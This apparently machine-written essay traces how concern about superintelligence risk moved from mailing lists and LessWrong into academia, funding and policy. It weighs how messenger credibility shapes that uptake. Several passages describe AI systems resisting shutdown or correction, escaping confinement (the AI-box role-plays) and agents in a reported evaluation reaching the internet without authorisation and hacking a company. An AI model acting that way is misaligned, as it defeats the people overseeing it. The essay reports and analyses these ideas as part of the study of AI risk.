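# How Concern About Superintelligence Risk Spread Online, and How the Credibility of Its Messengers Affects Policy

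## The warning, the communities and the meaning of credibility

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every intellectual task. Some philosophers, computer scientists and company heads warn that such machines could escape human control and, at worst, cause human extinction. That would make them an existential risk, which is a risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People worked out most of this warning on mailing lists, blogs and forums, years before prize-winning scientists and legislators repeated it. This history raises the question of how far the warning's reception depends on who gives it and how they give it, which is separate from whether it is true.

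### The argument and its critics

The argument is roughly that companies build AI systems to pursue goals, but nobody can write down everything that people want, so a system's goals may differ from what its makers intended in ways they don't notice at first. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, gathers resources and keeps its goal unchanged, so a capable system would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off or alter it, even without malice. Engineers can overcome that resistance in a weak system and fix the fault, but a system far better than its overseers at planning, persuading and finding security holes could foresee their corrections and block them, and people might not get a second try. If AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, the change from a weak system to a superior one could come fast.

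*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays out much the same chain in five steps. Many of the chain's terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) gathered the early arguments. "Instrumental convergence" is his term for the tendency of very different goals to require the same sub-goals, such as survival.

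*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) illustrates the difficulty of correction with a simple formal example from work by Soares and colleagues. A machine that maximises some value has an off-button, and its designers assign a value to the button being pressed. If that value is too low, the machine resists being switched off. If it is too high, the machine has an incentive to provoke its overseers into pressing the button. If the value is set so that the machine is indifferent, it has an incentive to gamble by forcing a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

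Critics have disputed most of the links in the argument. Burden et al. discuss an objection from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who points out that most conceivable aeroplanes have a window open somewhere, but real ones fly with their windows shut because designers select for that. Likewise, even if most conceivable machine minds would seek power, it does not follow that the ones engineers choose to build will. Burden et al. conclude that each disputed premise is either unnecessary to the argument or still leaves it at least plausible, and they welcome the scrutiny for strengthening the case.

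Two recent documents show how scientists now describe the risk to governments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 independent experts, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". It concluded, from evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), writing later in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite an incident in which OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 of its AI agents to complete cyber evaluations in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues use the incident to illustrate how systems can break containment,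 which falls short of the permanent loss of control in the full argument.

### Venues and communities

Five venues recur in the history. The Extropians list was a mailing list for people who expected technology to bring enormous computing power and perhaps indefinite life. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky split off SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", as a list for the most startling of these ideas. In *My recollection of how this all got started*, one participant remembered long debates on SL4 over whether general AI would be dangerous by default. Overcoming Bias was a group blog on human reasoning, written mainly by Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. LessWrong, a forum "dedicated to improving human reasoning and decision-making", grew out of Yudkowsky's posts on that blog, and AI became one of its main subjects. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, and its topic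 page *Building the field of AI safety* collects posts on how to enlarge that field.

The people around Overcoming Bias and LessWrong form the rationalist community, whose boundaries are unclear even to its members. Effective altruism is a separate movement that uses evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good, and it has become a major funder of work on AI risk. Many people belong to both, but someone can give a tenth of their income to malaria charities without ever having read LessWrong. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* treats the overlapping groups as one "epistemic community", a network with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Its evidence comes from forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

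AI safety and AI ethics are research fields, and only some of their researchers belong to these movements. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety from Bostrom and Yudkowsky to an engineering agenda of preventing side effects, stopping systems from gaming their targets and supervising systems too capable to check easily. AI ethics researchers start from existing harms, such as biased decisions, and ask whose values a system serves. Many of them think talk of extinction draws money and attention away from those harms. Some safety researchers reply that calls for justice are hard to turn into a specification.

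Even the term "AI safety" is disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. An audit of biased hiring software would then qualify. They find this definition in tension with the way many safety researchers and organisations talk.

Roytburg and Miller also measured the gap. Among 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. The division is real, but that figure makes it look cleaner than it is. They sorted papers by keywords, and 51% of authors with at least two papers came out as mixed.

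### What makes a messenger credible

Few people can check an argument about machines that do not exist yet, so most people judge the person making it. Psychologists call this judgment source credibility. Carl Hovland's group at Yale University, which did much of the founding work on persuasion, divided it into expertise, or how likely the audience thinks the speaker is to know the truth, and trustworthiness, or how likely it thinks the speaker is to tell it.

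Both are perceptions held by a particular audience. When Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, asked Yale students to rate a list of sources, 93.7% called the physicist Robert Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1.3% said the same of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Students in Moscow might well have rated *Pravda* above Oppenheimer.

In AI, a messenger can easily have one part of credibility without the other. A laboratory's chief scientist knows better than almost anyone what its systems can do, but also has a product to defend. An independent forum writer has no product to defend, but often lacks credentials. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. That freed them from some academic habits, but probably also left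 them without the university posts and refereed papers by which strangers recognise an expert.

Perceived motive, the audience's guess at why somebody is speaking, affects trustworthiness but deserves separate treatment because a public change of mind may seem sincere to one listener and suspicious to another. Swoboda and colleagues recount that Geoffrey Hinton, an AI researcher and Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise the company freely. That looks like testimony against interest, a statement that goes against the speaker's own interests and may be more credible as a result. They also cite the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who doubts people who go from praising AI to warning about it, and regards talk of extinction as a diversion by those who invest in AI companies.

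People tend to like speakers who seem to share their outlook, and some persuasion research has found that people judge a speaker they like to be more trustworthy, but not more competent. A pastor who warns a congregation about AI may gain trust without anyone supposing that he understands neural networks. None of these qualities guarantees persuasion. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of studies, found that credible sources usually persuade more but can persuade less under some conditions.

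The messenger is also distinct from the frame and the tone. The frame is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first, such as jobs, children, security or extinction. Tone is the manner of delivery, such as alarmed or measured. If a senator hears a sentence about runaway AI from Hinton and then the same sentence from an anonymous account, only the messenger has changed. If Hinton later talks to the senator about chatbots and children, the frame has changed.

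In public life, who gives a warning, which risks it covers and how it is written tend to change together. Yudkowsky argues that any superintelligence built with current methods will be uncontrollable and will lead to extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists loss of control as one of eight emerging risks and notes the uncertainties. If a ministry cites the report and ignores Yudkowsky, an observer cannot tell from that choice alone whether the reason is the contributors' credentials, the inclusion of extinction alongside more familiar risks, or the calmer prose.

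### From attention to enforcement

Policy uptake is like a ladder with five steps: a policymaker's attention, a public statement, a bill, a law and enforcement. The steps get much harder higher up. A meeting takes half an hour of a legislator's time, while passing a law requires a majority and makes enemies, and enforcement requires a budget and officials with the power to inspect.

The chance of reaching the top is a product of conditional chances:

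P(enforcement) = P(attention) × P(statement | attention) × P(bill | statement) × P(law | bill) × P(enforcement | law)

Take invented values of 0.4, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. The product is 0.002, or two chances in a thousand. Now suppose that a famous messenger doubles the chance of attention to 0.8. The product rises to four in a thousand, so a spectacular result on the lowest rung has barely moved the outcome. Even this assumes that the later chances stay put, and they may fall. Legislators whom only a celebrity could interest are probably less committed than those who came to the subject unprompted, and a prominent bill attracts opponents that an obscure one would escape. (The ladder is a simplification, of course. A clause can slip into a large statute without anybody having made a speech about it.)

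The campaign against autonomous weapons, which can select and kill targets by themselves, moved through the early stages quickly. Belfield (2020) reports in *Activism by the AI Community* that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in early 2013, and that the parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to take up the subject before the end of that year. In 2015, 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter. By 2020 there was still no international ban. Belfield fairly counts getting onto the agenda as an achievement, and he notes that the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions looked similar at the same stage.

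He also gives five conditions, from the political scientist Mai'a Cross, under which expert communities tend to persuade governments:

- the issue is uncertain and salient;
- the experts have access to decision-makers;
- good data exist, and the experts' goals fit the norms of existing institutions;
- the experts aim at an early or technical phase of policymaking;
- they appear credible and more united than their rivals.

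The condition about timing matters most for interpreting the ladder. If experts do best early, their success at winning attention is expected and gives little reason to predict that a law will follow.

California's Senate Bill 53, now law, addresses loss of control, and so does the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress. But a law can address this risk without covering the places where it arises. Chan and colleagues expect the first signs of runaway progress to appear inside AI companies, where AI systems do the research. They think the mandatory reporting rules now in force either cover that internal use inadequately or do not specify which indicators a company must report.

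### What each kind of evidence can settle

LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* puts the creation of SL4 "around 2001", while the *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first message to 6 February 2000. The difference is minor, but it illustrates why historians prefer a dated text to a memory. An archive can show that somebody had an idea by a certain date, but not that nobody had it earlier. Before SL4, the mathematician I. J. Good had described self-improving machines in 1965, and the writer Vernor Vinge had raised "physical extinction of the human race" in 1993. An archive also cannot show who read a message and believed it.

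Fieldwork and close reading reveal more about what people believe, because a researcher who interviews members of a community, or reads their writing at length, can learn what they take for granted. But these studies cover few people, and their findings depend heavily on whom the researcher chose. Counts of links and readers cover far more people but provide less information about each, and they are limited by their sources. Roytburg and Miller counted conference papers and left out preprints, so their network does not include the forums where much of the argument took place.

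Surveys measure what people think at one moment, in answer to one wording. The wording is a problem here because, as Swoboda and colleagues complain, writers on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. A respondent who fears an AI catastrophe may be thinking of a power cut. Surveys are also poor at identifying causes, as Hovland and Weiss explained using an Army orientation film. Viewers who thought the film was propaganda changed their opinions less than viewers who thought it was informational. Perhaps distrust of the film reduced its effect, or perhaps suspicious people resist every film.

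Hovland and Weiss gave students identical articles under trusted and distrusted names. Opinion moved towards the article in a net 23.0% of cases under the trusted names, against 6.6% under the distrusted ones. Randomised studies extend that logic by assigning versions by chance, so any difference in results beyond chance variation must come from the version. The result is established only for the people and setting studied. Hovland and Weiss's main analysis rests on 61 undergraduates who read about antihistamines, atomic submarines, steel and cinemas, a very different situation from that of a legislator facing a vote. A field experiment narrows part of that gap by measuring real behaviour, whereas a survey experiment usually records answers given minutes after reading.

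Records of contact with lawmakers show that a meeting took place, but seldom what it changed. Case histories put meetings, speeches and votes in order, and it is easy to mistake that order for an explanation. Some critics say that talk of extinction inflated investment in AI. The timing fits, since funding for generative AI nearly octupled from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion while the warnings multiplied. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this risk, reply that the success of ChatGPT could have produced both the investment and the alarm. Their explanation is simpler, but they do not test it either. Deciding between the two would require evidence beyond the dates, such as an investor's memo that gives reasons, or a country where the warnings spread but investment did not rise.

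## What archives show about the path from mailing lists to universities

The fear that machines might displace people is older than the computer. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) traced it to the English novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that machines would one day "hold the real supremacy over the world" and urged people to destroy every one of them. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". In 1959 the statistician I. J. Good described how a machine could be good enough to design a better machine, and wrote that the important thing would be to give such machines the aim of serving human beings. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, argued in 1993 that nobody could keep such a machine locked up, because a machine that thought a million times faster than its captors would eventually give them "helpful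 advice" that set it free. Most of the argument's parts were therefore in print before the web had many users. But these writers were known for other work, and none of them made a career of the problem. Good proposed an association to study it in 1970, and thirty years passed before anyone founded the Singularity Institute.

### From a private list to an institute

The Extropians list, which opened in 1991, gave the argument a regular audience. Its subscribers were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The journalist Tom Ough writes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) that the two often corresponded. Bostrom took degrees in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience, while Yudkowsky had quit high school to teach himself. This difference in credentials probably mattered less on a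 mailing list than it would have in a university, since subscribers could judge both men by their emails.

In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original purpose, as the founders wrote on its tax form, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The *Timeline of AI safety* dates a change in that wording to 2007. Yudkowsky's early essays already assumed that the first self-improving AI could gain nearly absolute physical power over the world, but he seems to have thought people could control it if they made it benevolent. Burden et al. say it is unclear exactly when the institute turned from creating advanced AI to preventing harm from it. Yudkowsky has called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

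Yudkowsky also used role-play to try to demonstrate Vinge's point about confinement. He played an AI shut in a box and able only to type, while a volunteer played the gatekeeper. Nathan Russell let him out in March 2002, David McFadzean in July of that year and Carl Shulman in August 2005. Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret, so the results could impress people who trusted the players but gave others no evidence to examine.

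The lists also had severe critics. In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated drafts of two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom was co-editing. One draft quoted Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who wanted machines to learn to recognise expressions of human happiness, and then immediately described a failed neural-network experiment by the US Army. Hibbard protested that he had never proposed networks like the Army's. In *Re: Two draft papers*, a message to SL4, the Extropians' chat list and two other lists, Hibbard (2006) added that Yudkowsky was "not demonstrating a general problem". Yudkowsky thought this kind of answer too easy, because anyone who has not written out an algorithm in mathematical detail can say that it lacks the flaw. The exchange served partly as peer review, although no editor could insist on changes, and Yudkowsky thanked Hibbard in the chapter.

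### "Their informality fails to impress"

Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006. There, and later on LessWrong, essays about AI appeared among many others on evidence and self-deception, so people who came to read about reasoning also came across the argument about superintelligence risk. This widened the audience beyond transhumanists but did less for Yudkowsky's standing with strangers, as an exchange on another forum illustrates.

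Felicifia was a small forum about utilitarian ethics. In 2007 Shulman, the third of the gatekeepers, posted there that AI with badly specified goals was the dominant existential risk, and that he was planning his studies and future income around it. He recommended two articles by Yudkowsky as a start. A user called gaverick was inclined to agree but wanted something more rigorous. He had read Yudkowsky's chapter on AI and some of his essays and SL4 posts, but wrote that "when I forward them to others, their informality fails to impress". Shulman asked whether gaverick had read Bostrom, and also suggested the futurist Ray Kurzweil on computing power and brain imaging.

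The complaint came from a sympathiser, Jason Matheny, who posted on Felicifia under his middle name, Gaverick, and later became founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre in Washington. Still, it is one sentence about an unknown number of recipients. The prose may have put them off, or the lack of a journal's name, an unfamiliar author, or the thesis itself. Shulman's answer doesn't separate these explanations either, because Bostrom both wrote more formally than Yudkowsky and had a post at Oxford.

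Only a minority of posts from the first Felicifia are still viewable in web archives. blakestacey, a user of awful.systems, a forum hostile to the rationalist community, copied this one to mock it. He may have quoted selectively, but he had no obvious reason to invent this line, which is milder than his own comments.

By 2010, LessWrong readers were publicly complaining about more than informality. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, one user argued that people quickly grow suspicious of anyone who seems to claim too much status. The user believed that some of Yudkowsky's statements made listeners less likely to work on existential risk than if they had never heard of it, and that donations to the Singularity Institute did net harm. In *Other Existential Risks*, the same user complained that nobody at the institute had explained in detail why to expect runaway AI so soon, and found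 Yudkowsky's replies "throwaway" when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pressed him about this in an online video debate. The user was guessing at other people's reactions and later partly retracted the criticism. In a 2014 note added to a third post, *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010), the user regretted the post's tone and said its criticism did not apply to the institute as it had become.

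Others wanted the missing steps in the argument. *What I would like the SIAI to publish* asked for a concise summary, with formulas that readers could use with their own estimates. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding "a clear logical argument" for the institute's central claim. He said that anyone who wanted such an argument basically had to construct it.

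The institute could write more formally when it chose. Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006) opens by observing that even "faceless corporations, meddling governments, reckless scientists" need a world in which to pursue their villainies. By contrast, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with an abstract that cites Good's 1965 paper and gives the later names for his idea, so a stranger would recognise it as a research paper from the first line.

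Formal writing had drawbacks too. Caplan (2016), an economist, answered a numbered list of Yudkowsky's theses and agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of the first thesis so "jargony" that he could not tell whether he agreed. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, recommends Bostrom's book to serious readers and "two highly informal posts" by the blogger Tim Urban to those who want something shorter. Informal writing could evidently put off the people to whom gaverick forwarded essays and still suit someone who wanted an introduction.

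### An address in Oxford

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) had meanwhile put the argument in academic terms. It grouped machine intelligence with nuclear war and nanotechnology in a single class of dangers, which let scholars compare it with the others. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which transhumanists had founded, so its vocabulary was more academic than its readership.

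James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had turned to writing about the future, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it funded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), enough for a few people for three years. According to institute lore, Bostrom won Martin over at a university dinner. Ough treats this story cautiously, noting that Bostrom insists there was no single turning point and cannot recall which dinner happened when, and that Martin died in 2013. The institute's early research mainly concerned the ethics of human enhancement, and its staff turned more towards AI in the early 2010s, when machine learning was advancing.

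The gift did provide a respectable institutional base, and references followed. The chapter that Yudkowsky had circulated on SL4 came out in *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008. Bostrom (2009) then cited Yudkowsky for the claim that superintelligent machines could determine whether humanity has a future. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) drafted a chapter together, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, for a Cambridge University Press handbook. The claim had hardly changed since the mailing lists, but sceptical outsiders could now look it up in a library.

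Shulman rose by a similar route. Six years after his post on Felicifia, he was a research associate at FHI, and GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013) records its staff consulting him on catastrophic risks. The astronomer Martin Rees took the danger of human extinction seriously, but he had placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". He later co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel were the main funders of the small network of organisations working on AI risk before 2013.

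### One idea in several wordings

Instrumental convergence is the idea that most goals call for survival and resources, and enough written versions of it exist to compare their wording. Good described part of it in 1970. He answered people who proposed switching off a dangerous machine by saying that it might recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid and then replace them with robots "in order to make sure that it is not switched off". Good himself compared this scheming machine to a politician. Thomas Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1* went further, with a computer worm that seeks both survival and resources and fakes its own death to gain time.

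In Bostrom's 2003 example, a machine with the trivial goal of making paperclips turns "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into factories because that produces the most paperclips. The example doesn't require the machine to scheme. The most famous version of this idea is in the chapter Yudkowsky had circulated on SL4, where he wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". In the version that Caplan quotes, the atoms go into paperclips and leaving you alive has an opportunity cost, which is the same idea in an economist's terms.

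In a 2008 paper, "The Basic AI Drives", the computer scientist Steve Omohundro extended the paperclip argument to almost any goal. He added self-improvement to the list of things an AI would pursue, alongside survival, resources and keeping its goal unchanged. The word "drives" is unfortunate because it suggests hunger or ambition, whereas Omohundro argued that the behaviour follows from planning alone.

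Two years later came a qualification from inside the institute's own circle. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, pointed out that a reason to want resources is not yet a reason to fight people for them. Everything depends on how conflict compares with cooperation. If *p* is the AI's chance of winning, *W* and *L* are the values it puts on winning and losing, and *C* is what it expects from cooperating, then it has reason to fight only if

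*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* > *C*

Suppose an AI values winning at 100, losing at 0 and cooperating at 60, which are invented numbers. It gains by fighting only if its chance of winning is above 60%. An AI that might win but probably wouldn't is therefore less dangerous, because it is both less likely to succeed and less inclined to try.

Bostrom's later version, in a 2012 paper and then his book, is the most cautiously worded. As Burden et al. summarise it, AI systems are *likely* to converge on behaviours that help with *many* goals. Because it leaves room for exceptions, this version is easier to defend than Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms, which leaves none but is much easier to remember.

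Good and Omohundro published in ordinary academic form, and Yudkowsky's sentence went from a mailing list into a scholarly collection without passing through a journal, so the order of these documents does not fit a simple path from forum to paper to book. The lists were one of several places where people worked on the idea, although most of the people who combined the pieces had met there.

### The book and its famous readers

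*Superintelligence* (2014) began as a chapter on AI in a book Bostrom was writing about catastrophic risks in general, and grew until it replaced the rest. Readers of LessWrong already knew much of its argument, but it was new to most other people, who could now read it in one volume by an Oxford professor. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book in public. Sam Altman, then the new head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the topic. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee.

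Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Hawking, Gates and Musk were not known for AI research, and none of them added to the argument, but they brought it to newspaper readers who would never have visited a forum. Musk also gave money to FHI and others, and Ough describes his donation as the first major funding for technical work on AI safety. Critics later used Musk's enthusiasm against FHI.

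In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then less than a year old, brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico with people who had spent years on the risk argument. The open letter that came out of the meeting called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". It mentioned benefits and "potential pitfalls" but not extinction or superintelligence, although an attached list of research priorities discussed long-term control. Leading machine-learning researchers signed it alongside Hawking and Musk. The organisers had changed both how the argument was framed and who was associated with it, so nobody can tell from the signatures which change persuaded the researchers.

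Burden et al. suggest only that the book's publicity "may have contributed" to the growth in research and funding that followed. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had taken off in 2012 and gave people a separate reason to take capable AI seriously. The archives show that the book's famous readers did not start the interest of Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and became the field's largest funder, though they may have strengthened it. Open Philanthropy made AI a focus in 2016, after those readers had spoken, but two relevant conversations took place before the book came out. GiveWell consulted Shulman in September 2013, and in January 2014 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky discussed existential risk with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky, saying that he preferred the broader category of global catastrophic risks (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014).

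### What machine-learning researchers kept

Some practitioners had a low opinion of the early messengers. On LessWrong in 2012, one commenter reported that mainstream AI developers saw Yudkowsky as bright but full of wrong intuitions, because he had not built practical systems. Another asked Muehlhauser to describe Vinge as a "professor of computer science" as well as a novelist, since many people dismissed the risk as science fiction. Some technology leaders still rejected the concern after famous people had taken it up. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared it to fear of overpopulation on Mars, and Mark Zuckerberg publicly dismissed it in 2017.

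"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) gave researchers problems they could work on. Its authors came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and their main example was a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it that vases matter, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it because it is rewarded for seeing no mess. They also asked how people can supervise a system without checking everything it does, how it can explore without doing damage, and how it will behave in conditions unlike its training. They argued that one need not invoke superintelligence to discuss accidents productively, and that doing so could make the discussion needlessly speculative. The paper kept much of the earlier worry about badly specified goals but did not lead with extinction.

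The older network was also involved. Paul Christiano, one of the paper's authors, spent time at FHI, as did another researcher, Jan Leike. Both helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a system on people's judgments of its outputs.

Academics who kept the larger claim traced it to different sources. Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in 2016 that the risk of a machine more intelligent than the people who set its objectives had been "stated clearly by Norbert Wiener in 1960". Wiener was a celebrated mathematician at MIT. The citation is accurate, and it also meant that readers didn't have to judge an internet forum.

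Funding followed the move into laboratories and policy centres. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. In 2019 it gave $55 million over five years to the Washington centre that Matheny directed. Several people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, and the *Timeline of AI safety* puts Tallinn's grants for that year at $15–20 million, much of it for AI safety. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 ended a new source of funding. When OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month, people warning about superintelligence already had university posts, company teams and grant-makers, which they could draw on for the public letters of 2023.

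### Who kept the record

Participants wrote much of this history. Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute when he compiled his timeline. Ough is a journalist, but he relied on interviews with Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg, and Bostrom hosts the chapter on his website. The participants were well placed to know what happened, but they also had some reason to remember it as a struggle in which they were proved right.

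Muehlhauser said he made his timeline to reduce "unwarranted hero worship" by showing how many people had contributed. One commenter objected that he had cherry-picked the believers. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised these ideas before 1993, where his timeline stops, and the commenter replied that hardly anyone writes a rebuttal of an idea before it becomes popular. This is a strong point, because computer scientists who heard the argument in 1985 and dismissed it without writing a reply left no record in the archives.

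Gaps in the records also distort the picture. Subscribers to the Extropians list had agreed to keep its early discussions private, so its most formative years are the hardest to study. Muehlhauser wrote that this period ended in 1998, but conceded that he probably had the year wrong after a reader pointed out that the surviving archive includes messages from 1996 and 1997. The same reader had noticed that the site hosting the messages blocked search engines, and made a public copy. Memory is also unreliable. In *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, Jacy Anthis dates the start of Felicifia to 2008, which would put Shulman's 2007 post before the forum existed. The *Timeline of Felicifia* resolves the discrepancy by listing a first site in late 2006 and a replacement around October 2008.

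Outsiders also left records, though fewer. Dale Carrico, a critic of transhumanism, published *The Superlative Summary* on his blog in 2007. A commenter there set out Carrico's view that much of the movement's rhetoric promised radically unlikely things, such as immortality. Some people reached the warning on their own. The American judge Richard Posner discussed the dangers of general AI at length in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). The institute's staff reviewed the book in 2013 and found most of its analysis consistent with Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, but saw no sign that Posner had taken it from either of them.

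## What fieldwork and close reading show about the community

Archival records rarely show how someone who had never heard of an idea came to plan a career around it. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang examined how social, intellectual and organisational practices built the AI safety community and keep it going. They studied how its members recruit, forecast, publish and award prizes in order to describe its epistemic culture, the set of habits by which a field decides what it knows.

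Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, interviewed Ahmed about how the study began. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed kept meeting members of a "tightly clustered community" at academic and industry events. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding it, and she wanted to know what effect his money would have. She remembers asking her co-authors why the work would matter if the community dissolved within a year, but the community grew. Ahmed is a critic as well as an observer, and in the same interview she warned policymakers against the "manufactured urgency" of AI safety.

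### From a reading group to an office

Ahmed and colleagues open their paper with an imagined computer science student at an American university. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In the evenings, the student reads safety papers posted on the same forums. The student notices only later how far one community has guided these decisions, and how much it now influences companies, journalists and officials. Ahmed and colleagues say this approximates a real path, but they do not say how many students have followed it or how many stopped after one meeting.

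Forums give people worried about superintelligence things to read and others to talk to, and career advice helps them act on that worry when choosing a job. This advice is often posted on the forums themselves. For example, 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that grew out of effective altruism, posted its long profile *Preventing an AI-Related Catastrophe* on the EA Forum, where readers could argue with it in the comments.

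New members then have a reason to recruit others. *Why Field Builders Need More Skin in the Game*, a LessWrong post, describes the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" that anyone who brings in two people like themselves has doubled their impact. If the recruiter does no research, the field gains two researchers in place of one. But the post points out that if everybody reasoned like this, nobody would be left to do the research.

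People can also join before they are convinced. Ahmed kept meeting people in effective altruist merchandise who told her they disagreed with some of the ideas but really liked the community. According to Transformer, many prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's writings, including his long Harry Potter fan fiction, led them to enter the field. Others came for grants. Bankman-Fried's foundation, the FTX Future Fund, paid for some computer science professors to take a semester off teaching to do research, and Ahmed says they saw it as just another source of money and didn't look into the ideas behind it.

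People move into government by a similar route. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center and then became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the *First Monday* issue, told Hendrix that effective altruist and related non-profits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, though he gave no source for the figure.

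### Putting numbers on the future

Forecasting lets newcomers discuss superintelligence without mastering the whole argument, because a probability is easy to repeat and dispute. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) calls forecasting a common feature of AI safety research, and the forums turned it into a competition.

In *Amplify Rohin's Prediction on AGI Researchers*, the research organisation Ought asked forum readers to improve a forecast by the safety researcher Rohin Shah. He was predicting when a majority of researchers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, would agree with safety concerns. Shah published his initial probabilities, and entrants could either post evidence that might change his mind or predict what he would believe after reading everyone's comments. Entrants could therefore do well by understanding Shah, even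 if they didn't understand AGI researchers.

In 2022, the Future Fund published its own probabilities and offered $500,000 to anyone whose analysis moved one of them past a stated threshold.

| Claim | Future Fund's estimate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or a drastic loss of potential through loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
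| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

The 15% in the first row is conditional on AGI arriving by 2070, so the overall risk is lower. The fund puts the chance of AGI at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100, so the chance by 2070 must lie between those figures. Multiplying by 15% gives a 3% to 9% chance of AGI by 2070 followed by catastrophe. A reader who remembers only "15%" overstates the fund's estimate by a factor of roughly two to five.

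The fund dissolved after FTX's bankruptcy. Open Philanthropy later ran its own contest and gave the two first prizes, of $50,000 each, to essays that challenged common arguments for alarm. One argued that financial markets are not pricing in transformative AI within thirty years, and the other that human evolution gives no evidence for a sudden jump in AI capabilities that outpaces safety. A second prize of $37,500 went to an essay that put the chance of deceptive AI at under 1% by default. The judges' own estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe, given AGI by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. After the results came out, EA Forum readers asked how the winning essays had changed the funder's views.

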